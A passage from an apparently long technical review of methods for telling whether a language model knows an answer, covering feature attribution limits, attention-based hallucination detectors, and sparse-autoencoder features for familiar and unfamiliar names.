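Disagreement within one method is harder to explain away. Li, He and colleagues trained the same classifier four times on the same data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts, and used scaled attention to select the top quarter of the words. For each pair of ordinary models, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either was between 0.33 and 0.44. REGEX raised this only to between 0.41 and 0.56. The models may have relied on different words, in which case each attribution could be faithful. But a rule such as "trust answers that rest on these words" would then have to be learned separately for each model.

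### Overconfidence carries over into the attributions

Many attribution methods measure importance by changes in the model's confidence, so they depend on how reliable that confidence is. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) write in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* that a model's limitations and biases directly affect its explanations.

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, studied the simplest such method, which removes one word at a time and records the fall in confidence. Neural networks can be highly confident even about meaningless text snippets, so a small change in confidence may be a poor indication of whether the word was evidence. The researchers replaced confidence with "conformity". To measure it, they found the 75 training examples whose representations were closest to the input's at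 each layer, and calculated the share that belonged to the predicted class. A prediction has high conformity only if the training data support it at every layer. The replacement hardly changed accuracy (86.6% instead of 86.7% for one network on SST).

The conformity-based method highlighted fewer words than the confidence-based one, an average of 3.65 compared with 5.79 in sentences averaging 20 words. To test for a known kind of error, the researchers put "terribly" before praise in 66 positive examples, as in "terribly impressive", and ranked the words in each example from most to least negative contribution. With confidence, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.68, close to the most negative, even though its meaning in context was positive. With conformity, its average rank was 7.9.

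Wallace and colleagues saw no improvement in the highlighted words after calibrating the model with temperature scaling, which lowers its confidence on both the full sentence and the sentence with a word missing. They judged this by eye and on text. Scafarto and colleagues measured improvements for some methods on images, so calibration may still help elsewhere.

These results are limited as evidence about faithfulness because Wallace and colleagues preferred highlights that matched human judgement, and a model may really treat "terribly" as a negative word. If so, the confidence-based attribution describes the model correctly and the cleaner one hides a flaw. Conformity also misses repeated evidence. If a review praises a film in four different ways, removing one changes little, and no word may get a high attribution even though the prediction is well supported. Someone who took weak attributions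 as a sign of doubt would wrongly distrust that prediction.

Evidence spread over many words is difficult for other methods too. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested attributions for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by masking the words they ranked highest. On film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment, every competing method did sharply worse.

### Masked inputs are themselves unnatural

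Removing words creates text that hardly anyone would write, so the model's response may reflect the strange input more than the missing words. This problem affects LIME and SHAP. It also affects the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, so an attribution can score badly because of behaviour that the test itself caused. Amara and colleagues add that changing the number or position of words can affect an explanation directly, apart from any effect on the model's answer.

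Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave language models a passage containing an answer and checked how highly each attribution method ranked the answer word when the model had copied it. A method scored 1 for ranking the word first, 1/2 for second, 1/10 for tenth, and so on. When models were given a single passage that contradicted their memory, integrated gradients had a median score of 0.310. Feature ablation, which replaces each word in turn with a padding symbol, had a median of 0.175, and its results varied the most between models and datasets.

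Sun and colleagues suspect that the padding symbols make the input unlike the text the model was trained on and can cause unpredictable changes. They add that explaining only the first piece of each answer may also be a cause. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of masking, especially since integrated gradients also start from an artificial input made entirely of padding.

### What the impossibility results prove

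Better engineering might fix some of these faults, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to all methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions, added to a base value taken from a chosen baseline, equal the model's output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have on its own.

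Suppose a model's probability of approving a loan depends only on income, and is 0.2 at the baseline income of $20,000 and 0.9 for an applicant who earns $50,000. Completeness fixes the attribution of income at +0.7. But around $50,000 the probability may still be rising with income, or it may have passed its peak and be falling. The attribution is +0.7 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether earning slightly more would help the applicant.

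The theorem generalises this. Pick any two ways in which a model might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling. For any attribution value, there are models that respond in each way and receive that same value. A user who sees only the attribution must therefore guess. If specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model, then

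specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which a coin toss also achieves.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The proof then keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes it further away until the attribution has the desired value.

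"No better than guessing" describes the worst case, so it does not mean that every SHAP chart is random. Bilodeau and colleagues still give two reasons to take it seriously. First, for a family of very simple curves with randomly drawn coefficients, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction for the slope at least a quarter of the time. Second, in experiments with trained neural networks, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at the practical tasks of telling whether to increase or decrease a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

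A plain gradient can still reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in the input, because that is what it measures. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. Jha and colleagues' confidence measure takes much the same approach, checking how often an answer stays the same when the evidence for it is removed.

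The theorem matters less for detecting knowledge than its title suggests. It covers features with many possible values, whereas SHAP for text often treats a word as either present or absent. It also concerns what an attribution guarantees about any model in a large class, so some pattern of attributions could still correlate with errors in one particular model on one kind of question, as Ye and Durrett found. The theorem does mean that such a pattern needs testing on that model, because the mathematics of SHAP does not guarantee it.

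*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof in Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two words nearly always occur together, one model may rely on the first and an equally good model on the second. A faithful ranking would then differ between the models, so it would not be stable. Leaving the two words unordered avoids this conflict but makes the ranking incomplete. This may partly explain why copies of the same classifier produce such different lists of top words.

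Explanations can also be manipulated deliberately, so a reassuring one offers little protection against someone who wants to mislead.

### Methods that flag their own poor explanations

One response to these problems is to withhold or repair explanations that are likely to be bad. Computing SHAP exactly takes a model run for every combination of features, or over a million runs for a 20-word text. A faster option is to train a second model to predict the attributions in a single step, but its predictions are sometimes far off. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) applies selective prediction to these predicted attributions.

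1. Estimate how unreliable the cheap explanation is. One way is to train 20 copies of the explainer and measure how much their attributions differ. Another is to train a model to predict the explainer's error.
2. Keep the cheap explanation if the estimated error is below a threshold.
3. Otherwise, compute a rough SHAP explanation from a limited number of model runs and take a weighted average of the two.

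The estimates identified poor explanations well. On Yelp reviews, the half of the explanations rated most reliable had an average squared distance from carefully computed SHAP explanations of below 0.07, compared with 0.11 for all explanations. For a classifier of toxic text, the average was below 0.007, compared with 0.032.

This solves a narrower problem than unfaithfulness. Monteiro Paes and colleagues mainly measure how close a low-compute explanation comes to full SHAP, so their method would give no warning if full SHAP itself misdescribed the model. Removing the words that the repaired explanations ranked highest did reduce the classifiers' accuracy more than removing the words that the low-compute explanations ranked highest, but that test again relies on unnatural inputs.

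### Checking attributions against a known source

Sun and colleagues' study, which the journal *Computational Linguistics* accepted in March 2026, avoids this difficulty by creating cases where the right explanation is known. For example, the researchers take a model that has learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport and give it a passage that places the club in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used its memory. A faithful attribution should give the passage more weight when the model answers "Ankara".

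They tested feature ablation, integrated gradients, attention and their own method, MechLight, on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. MechLight finds the attention head (one of the many parallel units that compute attention weights) that most favours the model's answer over the alternative, and highlights the words that head draws on.

One measure of how informative the attributions were is how much the five highest scores in the passage reduced uncertainty about which source the model had used. With a single contradictory passage, the typical reduction was 19.8% for feature ablation and 16.5% for MechLight, but only about 9% for integrated gradients and attention. Integrated gradients did poorly even though it had scored well on the usual faithfulness tests and often ranked a copied answer near the top. A method can evidently find the answer in a passage without showing whether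 the model took it from there.

The model was given two contradictory passages, and the task was to tell which one it had used. MechLight reduced the uncertainty about which passage it was by 24.9%, and feature ablation by 17.9%. All four methods did worse on long passages. They were also biased by position, whichever passage the model had used. Feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while the two attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one. When the methods missed a copied answer, they often highlighted punctuation, names near the answer, or question words such as "who".

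MechLight's lead may be partly due to the experimental design. The method chooses its attention head according to which answer the model gave, and in these experiments one can tell from the answer alone whether it came from memory or the passage. Highlights from a head that promotes the remembered answer would probably differ from those of a head that promotes the passage's answer, even if neither described the whole computation well.

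The test also works only when the passage contradicts the model's memory. In ordinary use the two often agree, so a correct answer could have come from either one. Sun and colleagues note that no comparable standard exists for checking attributions in those cases.

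## Attention patterns as signs of an unsupported answer

Sun and colleagues could tell whether a model had used a passage only because they chose passages that contradicted its memory. Attention weights, which set how much a transformer draws on each earlier token (a short piece of text), might show this more generally. A model that answers from a document should attend to it heavily, so an answer written with little attention to the document may be unsupported.

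### Whether attention explains the output

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights do not faithfully explain a model's predictions. Their main conclusions concern an older type of network with a single layer of attention. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, although those two measures agreed well with each other. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights of trained models, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and often got almost the same prediction.

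Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlation but reject the argument from alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each input after training and did not show that any working model would compute such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

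They also took the attention weights from a trained network and gave them to a simpler one that reads each word in isolation. When the task was to identify diabetes from hospital notes, the simpler network reached an F1 of 0.75 with these weights, 0.70 when it learned its own, and 0.40 when every word counted equally. Its F1 was only 0.50 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. But the alternative weights did just as well at distinguishing two kinds of anaemia, and on three of the six datasets the original network hardly needed attention.

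The dispute has continued. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) supported Jain and Wallace's position after experiments with human users, while *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the task.

A detector can work whoever is right, because the numbers only have to differ often enough between good and bad answers, as with Ye and Durrett's error predictor.

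### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the attention on the given text with the attention on the answer written so far. For each attention head, they compute

lookback ratio = C / (C + R)

where C is the average weight on a token of the given text and R is the average weight on a token of the answer so far.

The table shows an invented attention matrix for one head. The given text is a start marker, "Price" and "$40", and the model has written "It costs". Each row except the last shows how one token distributes its attention over itself and earlier tokens, and its values add up to 1. The last row gives the sink scores, explained below.

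| Attention from | Start marker | Price | $40 | It | costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1.00 | | | | |
| Price | 0.80 | 0.20 | | | |
| $40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | | |
| It | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | |
| costs | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| **Sink score** | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model uses the "costs" row to choose its next token. The average weight on the given text is (0.40 + 0.05 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.25, and the average weight on the answer is (0.15 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.125. The lookback ratio is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125) = 0.67.

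The ratio can stay the same when a head stops drawing on relevant text. If the weight of 0.30 on "$40" moved to the start marker, this head would no longer draw on the price, but the ratio would still be 0.67.

Llama-2-7B, the model in the main experiments, has 1,024 heads and so gives 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each ratio over a stretch of the answer. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each ratio a fixed weight, to predict from these averages whether the stretch was supported. They used 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions that came with documents, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts.

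On stretches of text whose boundaries were already marked, the detector had an AUROC of 0.91 for question answering and 0.89 for summaries. A detector trained on one task and tested on the other reached 0.85 on summaries and 0.82 on questions. But in practice, nobody knows in advance where an unsupported claim begins. When the researchers cut the answers into windows of eight tokens, the AUROC on the task the detector wasn't trained on fell to 0.66 in both directions. A classifier trained on the model's activations did worse, reaching at most 0.59.

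In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) later split the same data so that no text appeared in both the training and test sets, and scored every token separately. Lookback Lens then reached 0.72 on questions and 0.74 on summaries, even when trained and tested on the same task. The stricter split may explain some of the drop, but judging single tokens is also harder than judging marked stretches of text.

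The detector's coefficients show that more attention to the given text went with supported answers in some heads but with unsupported answers in others. When a detector trained on questions was tested on summaries, the 100 most influential heads drawn from both kinds gave an AUROC of 0.83, compared with about 0.75 for 100 heads of either kind alone. Chuang and colleagues suspect that some heads keep an answer consistent with itself and so need to attend to what the model has already written. Low attention to the given text is therefore a warning sign only in certain heads, and finding them requires labelled examples.

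### Attention sinks and the sink score

Much of a model's attention goes to tokens with little meaning, such as the start marker, spaces and punctuation. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. One proposed explanation is that sinks prevent a model from mixing too much information across tokens. Each token passes on a list of numbers called a value vector, scaled by the attention it receives. Sinks typically have small value vectors, so attending to them often changes little.

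Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, use the average attention each token receives to detect wrong answers. If a text has T tokens, numbered from 0 to T − 1, and A(u, i) is the attention from token u to token i, the sink score of token i is

s(i) = [1 / (T − i)] × Σ A(u, i)

where the sum runs from u = i to u = T − 1. The score is simply the average of the filled cells in the token's column. For the start marker, it is (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.70. Moving the weight of 0.30 from "$40" to the start marker raises the marker's score to 0.76 and lowers that of "$40" from 0.20 to 0.10. The sink scores therefore register the change that the lookback ratio misses.

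The detector, SinkProbe, keeps the highest few scores from every attention head and feeds them to a logistic regression. It does not record which tokens the scores came from.

Binkowski and colleagues argue that several earlier detectors depend on sinks without their designers having intended it. The clearest case is the method of Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*. It treats attention as a network of links between tokens and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Laplacian, which summarise the structure of the network. Because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, each eigenvalue reduces to

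λ(i) = s(i) − A(i, i)

which is the sink score minus the token's attention to itself. In the example, the eigenvalues are −0.30, −0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0. The start marker, which had the highest sink score, now has the lowest value. This will usually happen, since the first token can attend only to itself and its eigenvalue can never be above zero. The relation is exact, but the two methods can pick out different tokens.

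Sinks are less closely related to three other detectors. One measures how much attention tokens place on themselves, which falls when sinks absorb more attention. Another, MTopDiv, connects the answer to the prompt through the strongest attention links, which often involve sinks. The third, the lookback ratio, has no direct formula in terms of sink scores, but a head that gives more weight to a sink has less left for other tokens. These arguments show that sinks can influence the detectors, but not that sinks are why the detectors work.

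### SinkProbe on seven datasets

Binkowski and colleagues tested SinkProbe on four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 labelled most of the answers by comparing them with reference answers, and a program checked the answers to school maths problems. For each dataset, the researchers trained each detector on four fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest. They did this five times, holding out a different fifth each time. The table gives the average AUROC for the largest model, Mistral-Nemo. Three other methods did not have the highest AUROC on any dataset for this model.

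| Dataset | Content | SinkProbe | Lookback Lens | MTopDiv | Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School maths | 0.811 | 0.841 | 0.813 | 0.804 |
| UMWP | Maths, including unanswerable problems | 0.876 | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.847 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.860 |
| NQ-Open | Questions from Google searches | 0.787 | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.765 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.821 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.806 |
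| HaluEvalQA | Questions chosen to test hallucination | 0.849 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.831 |
| SQuADv2 | Questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.790 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.777 |

SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Its lead was usually around 0.01, which is often less than the variation between the five test sets. On TruthfulQA, for example, it led by 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.052. Its clearest lead was on UMWP with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, where it scored 0.879 and the best other method scored 0.838. But on the same dataset with the three-billion-parameter Llama, it scored 0.757 and another method scored 0.809.

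The experiment compared sink scores only with other methods that use attention. It therefore supports sink scores as a compact summary of attention, but it cannot show whether they are more informative than the model's own confidence.

### Supported by the text or known from training

Whether a text supports an answer is separate from whether the model knows the answer from training. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a passage stating that Google was founded in 2001. The passage supports the answer "2001", which is false, and contradicts "1998", which is true and which a model may well know.

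Datasets for testing detectors differ in which of these they measure:

| What counts as an error | Datasets |
|---|---|
| The given text does not support the answer | News summaries (CNN/DM), Natural Questions with documents, RAGTruth, SQuAD-v2 with passages, FaithEval |
| The model answers wrongly from memory | TriviaQA, NQ-Open, TruthfulQA, Movies, PreciseWikiQA, Mu-SHROOM, PsiloQA |
| The model reasons wrongly | GSM8K, UMWP, Math |

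Natural Questions and NQ-Open have similar names, but Chuang and colleagues supply documents with Natural Questions in their experiments, whereas in NQ-Open the model gets only the question. In the sink study, the four models probably never saw the SQuADv2 passages. Binkowski and colleagues describe the dataset as reading comprehension, but they list a "nocontext" version, and the models got between 76% and 82% of the answers wrong. The passages may also have been missing for HaluEvalQA, where the models got 65% to 74% wrong.

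If so, the sink study mostly tested memory and reasoning, and hardly tested whether attention reveals an unsupported answer. Lookback Lens still scored 0.866 on TriviaQA, where the "given text" was just the question and instructions, with no document. The probe must have relied on some other difference between right and wrong answers. That difference could be a sign of missing knowledge, or simply the kind of question or the length of the answer.

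Hajji and colleagues compared attention with repeated sampling on both kinds of error, using six open models. Semantic entropy samples ten answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures their spread. It was the best method on questions from Wikipedia and questions about invented entities, because models without the information tended to give a different answer each time. It did poorly on passages that contradicted themselves or lacked the answer, because models often gave the same unsupported answer every time.

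Their attention method works through an answer one token at a time. It updates a running confidence c from the token's probability p, an attention weight a and the previous confidence:

c = α × p + (1 − α) × a × c_previous

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. In the version meant for unsupported answers, a is the average attention to the input. On passages that contradict themselves, this version had an AUROC of 0.72 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 0.47 for semantic entropy and 0.50 for a score based on token probabilities alone.

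Attention to the input explains little of this advantage. The original version of the method, which uses only attention to the previous token, already reached 0.71. The researchers also chose the α that gave the best AUROC on these benchmarks, which favours their method. The result is decent evidence that sampling misses consistent errors, but weaker evidence that attention to the source is what detects them.

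### Using the full attention graph

A sink score or lookback ratio reduces each attention head to a few numbers. Frasca and colleagues' detector, CHARM, keeps more of the attention pattern by treating each token as a point in a graph and each attention weight above 0.05 as a link. A neural network passes information along the links, updates its description of each token, and scores either individual tokens or the whole answer.

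On the re-divided data, CHARM had an AUROC of 0.75 on both questions and summaries, slightly above Lookback Lens. Token probabilities scored 0.50 and 0.54, so the attention patterns contained information about these unsupported answers that this simple measure of confidence did not.

Attention alone was not always enough when the model had no document. On questions about films, CHARM scored 0.80, ahead of a probe on activations at 0.77. On WinoBias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns, CHARM scored 0.70, behind a probe on activations at 0.77. Adding activations to CHARM raised its WinoBias score to 0.78 but lowered its scores on questions with documents and on summaries.

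CHARM lost much of its advantage on new datasets. It scored 0.64 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, behind Lookback Lens at 0.69. When trained on summaries and tested on questions, it scored 0.66, ahead of Lookback Lens at 0.62. Binkowski and colleagues' 2025 detector also did worse on datasets it had not been trained on, especially TruthfulQA.

Moving a detector to a new model is harder still. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback values of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and heads. For one unsupported token, the values of heads in the same positions were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.04), and other unsupported tokens gave similar results. There is therefore no reason to expect a detector that relies on particular heads in one model to work on the other.

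LEMON is a graph network designed so that its score does not depend on the order of the heads within a layer. The researchers trained it on answers from five models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. Its average AUROC for detecting unsupported answers was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for token probabilities, 0.52 for Lookback Lens and 0.48 for CHARM. LEMON also receives the token probabilities, but it still reached 0.66 without them, so most of its advantage came from attention.

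Although LEMON was trained only on answers based on given texts, it also worked on answers from memory by models that were not in its training data. Its AUROC averaged 0.68 over ten small test sets, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities. Some attention patterns therefore seem to accompany errors in both kinds of answer. This qualifies Hajji and colleagues' division between attention and sampling, but the results varied widely between models. LEMON scored 0.79 for one model and 0.55 for another, for which token probabilities scored higher.

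Wrong answers can even show opposite attention patterns in different models. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) found that attention tended to be more widely spread in wrong answers from Llama and Mistral models, while the tokens of wrong answers from Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B tended to attend more to themselves. Detection was weakest on Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four models and the one designed for reasoning. Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot distinguish missing knowledge from poor use of the context, or either from ordinary attention sinks.

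### What a person could learn from the probe

A high sink score may indicate an error, but Binkowski and colleagues call the scores a "correlational signal" and say they do not establish that sinks cause hallucinations. A hard question, for example, might make both a wrong answer and unusual attention more likely. To test for a cause, the researchers propose changing how sinks form and checking whether the model then makes fewer errors.

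The warning also depends on labelled errors. Lookback Lens needs about 1,000 to 2,000 annotated examples, and its poor results on new models suggest that each model needs its own examples. LEMON doesn't need new labels for each model, but it still learns from labelled answers by other models. All these methods require access to attention weights, which companies with closed models rarely provide.

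The larger problem for human readers is that they can't use SinkProbe's scores to check an answer. The probe takes ten scores from each head, for a total of 6,720 in the smallest Llama model and 12,800 in Mistral-Nemo. A version that sets most of its coefficients to zero still kept between 38 and 510 of them. The highest scores belonged mostly to start markers, spaces and punctuation, so a reader might learn, for example, that a comma received unusual attention in the twentieth layer.

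*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention with attributions traced backwards through the model, then combines these into links between whole phrases or sentences, which are easier to read than attention patterns. In the paper's analysis, unsupported statements drew more on the model's earlier words and less on the retrieved documents, as the original idea about attention predicts. A reader could follow a link from a statement to the passage behind it and compare the two. But the detector also uses a language model trained to judge whether one text agrees with another, and applies it to the linked passages. It may therefore catch an unsupported statement by comparing the texts, even if the links themselves are not a sign of error.

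## Recognising the subject versus knowing the answer

Researchers have found internal features that respond to whether a model is familiar with a name. These features are easier to interpret than the thousands of values in an attention-based probe. They also influence whether the model answers or declines, so they are strong candidates for a readable sign of knowledge.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

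In *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the researchers searched for such features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations for one token, each d is the direction of a feature, each a is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Most of the a's are zero for any given token.

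The search had four steps:

1. Ask the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs.
2. Count an entity as known if the model gets at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it gets them all wrong. Drop the rest.
3. For each feature, subtract the share of known entities on which it is active from the share of unknown ones. Do the reverse to find features for known entities.
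4. Work out this score for each type of entity, and choose the feature whose lowest score is highest.

For example, a feature that is active on 90% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.80 for players. If its lowest score is 0.20, for songs, its overall score is 0.20. This rule favours features that work for all four types.

The features that best distinguished known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown entities were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

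Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the chat versions of the models answered questions. With the "unknown" feature added, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined far less often when they removed that direction from its weights. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, but it gave false details about him when the "known" feature was added.

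The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the model's normal activations, so the experiments are better evidence of what the features can do at high strength than of how much they do in ordinary use.

The mechanism seems to work partly through attention. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the position where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was known.

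It is easier to detect whether a model recognises a name than whether it will answer correctly. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones, excluding questions the model declined to answer. In an earlier two-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the best feature responds to text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Its activation just before the answer began separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but many wrong answers still looked more certain than right ones.

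### Declining by default

The AI company Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that it released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced which internal features influenced which others while the model answered a question. Their account of how it decides whether to answer runs as follows:

1. Any question in chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology.
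2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress both of these groups.
4. With the refusal suppressed, the model gives whichever answer its other features favour.

The model declines to answer by default, and familiarity with the subject switches this off. When asked about Michael Batkin in chat format, it replied that it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name.

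Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by strengthening or suppressing the features directly:

| Question about | Normal response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not decline |
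| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Suppress "known answer" | Eventually declines |

The third row contradicts the simple version of the account. Most of the interventions also had to be very strong to have an interesting effect, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They chose their examples from cases where the method worked, which was about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

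The Karpathy case matters most for detecting knowledge. The model credited Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the features that mark Michael Jordan as known were also active for Karpathy, and they held back the refusal because the model recognised him, even though it did not have the fact.

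Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such errors as misfires that can occur when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. That description is too narrow for this example. The model picked a plausible paper from Karpathy's field, so it evidently knew that he works on deep learning. A "known entity" feature shows that the model has some facts about a person, but the question may be about a different fact. Ferrando and colleagues' definition has the same gap, since a film is "known" once the model has answered two questions about it correctly, whatever the next question is.

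The features for Karpathy were less active than those for Jordan, so weaker activation might be a sign that the model does not know the answer. A single case cannot show whether an activation threshold would work across many names.

### Probes for invented names in long answers

A model often introduces names that weren't in the prompt, for instance when it cites court cases or medical studies in a long answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to mark invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them.

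The researchers had several models write detailed answers and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each entity as supported or not. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The researchers trained the probes on these labels to score each token from the model's activations, and each entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token. A second version also trains adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's activations to help the probe.

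The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The first column of results is for the best of three uncertainty measures. These measures use either the model's output probabilities or the spread of its repeated answers, as semantic entropy does.

| Test set | Best uncertainty measure | Probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
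| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Some of what the probes learned carries over to the medical and maths questions, which they were not trained on. They outperform the uncertainty measures most on long answers, which are closest to how people use these models. On those answers, probes trained only on short answers did about 0.10 worse than probes trained on long ones.

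A probe attached to one model also worked on another model's text, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In that test, the first model processes the finished text and the probe reads that model's activations. The probe has no access to how the other model arrived at its answer, so it must be detecting whether the text fits what the first model has learned, or whether it resembles text that tends to be wrong. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller models processing it had not learned the facts needed to recognise true statements.

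Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. In long factual answers, the better probe catches 72% of invented entities when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of supported ones. When they used the probes to stop a model from answering difficult short questions, a worthwhile reduction in false answers also meant losing about half of the correct ones.

Many false statements connect real people, places and dates in the wrong way. The method would also miss these, even with better labels, because they contain no invented entity to find.

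*HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds another detector from sparse-autoencoder features like those of Ferrando and colleagues. It first averages the feature activations for true answers in Gemma 2 9B, and assigns an answer higher "energy" the further its features are from this average. It then finds the layers where the energy gap between false and true answers grows, and selects the 100 features, out of 131,072, that most strongly favour the wrong answer over the right one. A logistic regression predicts errors from these features, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods on two question-answering datasets. The energy measure is useful only to the extent that false answers produce different feature activations from true ones.

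### True and false answers from one association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that many false answers do not look different from true ones in the model's internal state. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears with "Chicago" in text. A model that has learned this association may answer "Chicago" to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They count the first answer as true and the second as false, since Obama was born in Honolulu. (Obama taught in Chicago but studied elsewhere, though "worked in the city of" would make the same point.) The model uses the same association for both answers, so its internal state may not show which one is false.

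They contrast this with "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", where the model has learned nothing about the person and guesses "Portland". That gives three categories:

- A factual association is a right answer.
- An associated error is a wrong answer that depends strongly on what the model has learned about the subject.
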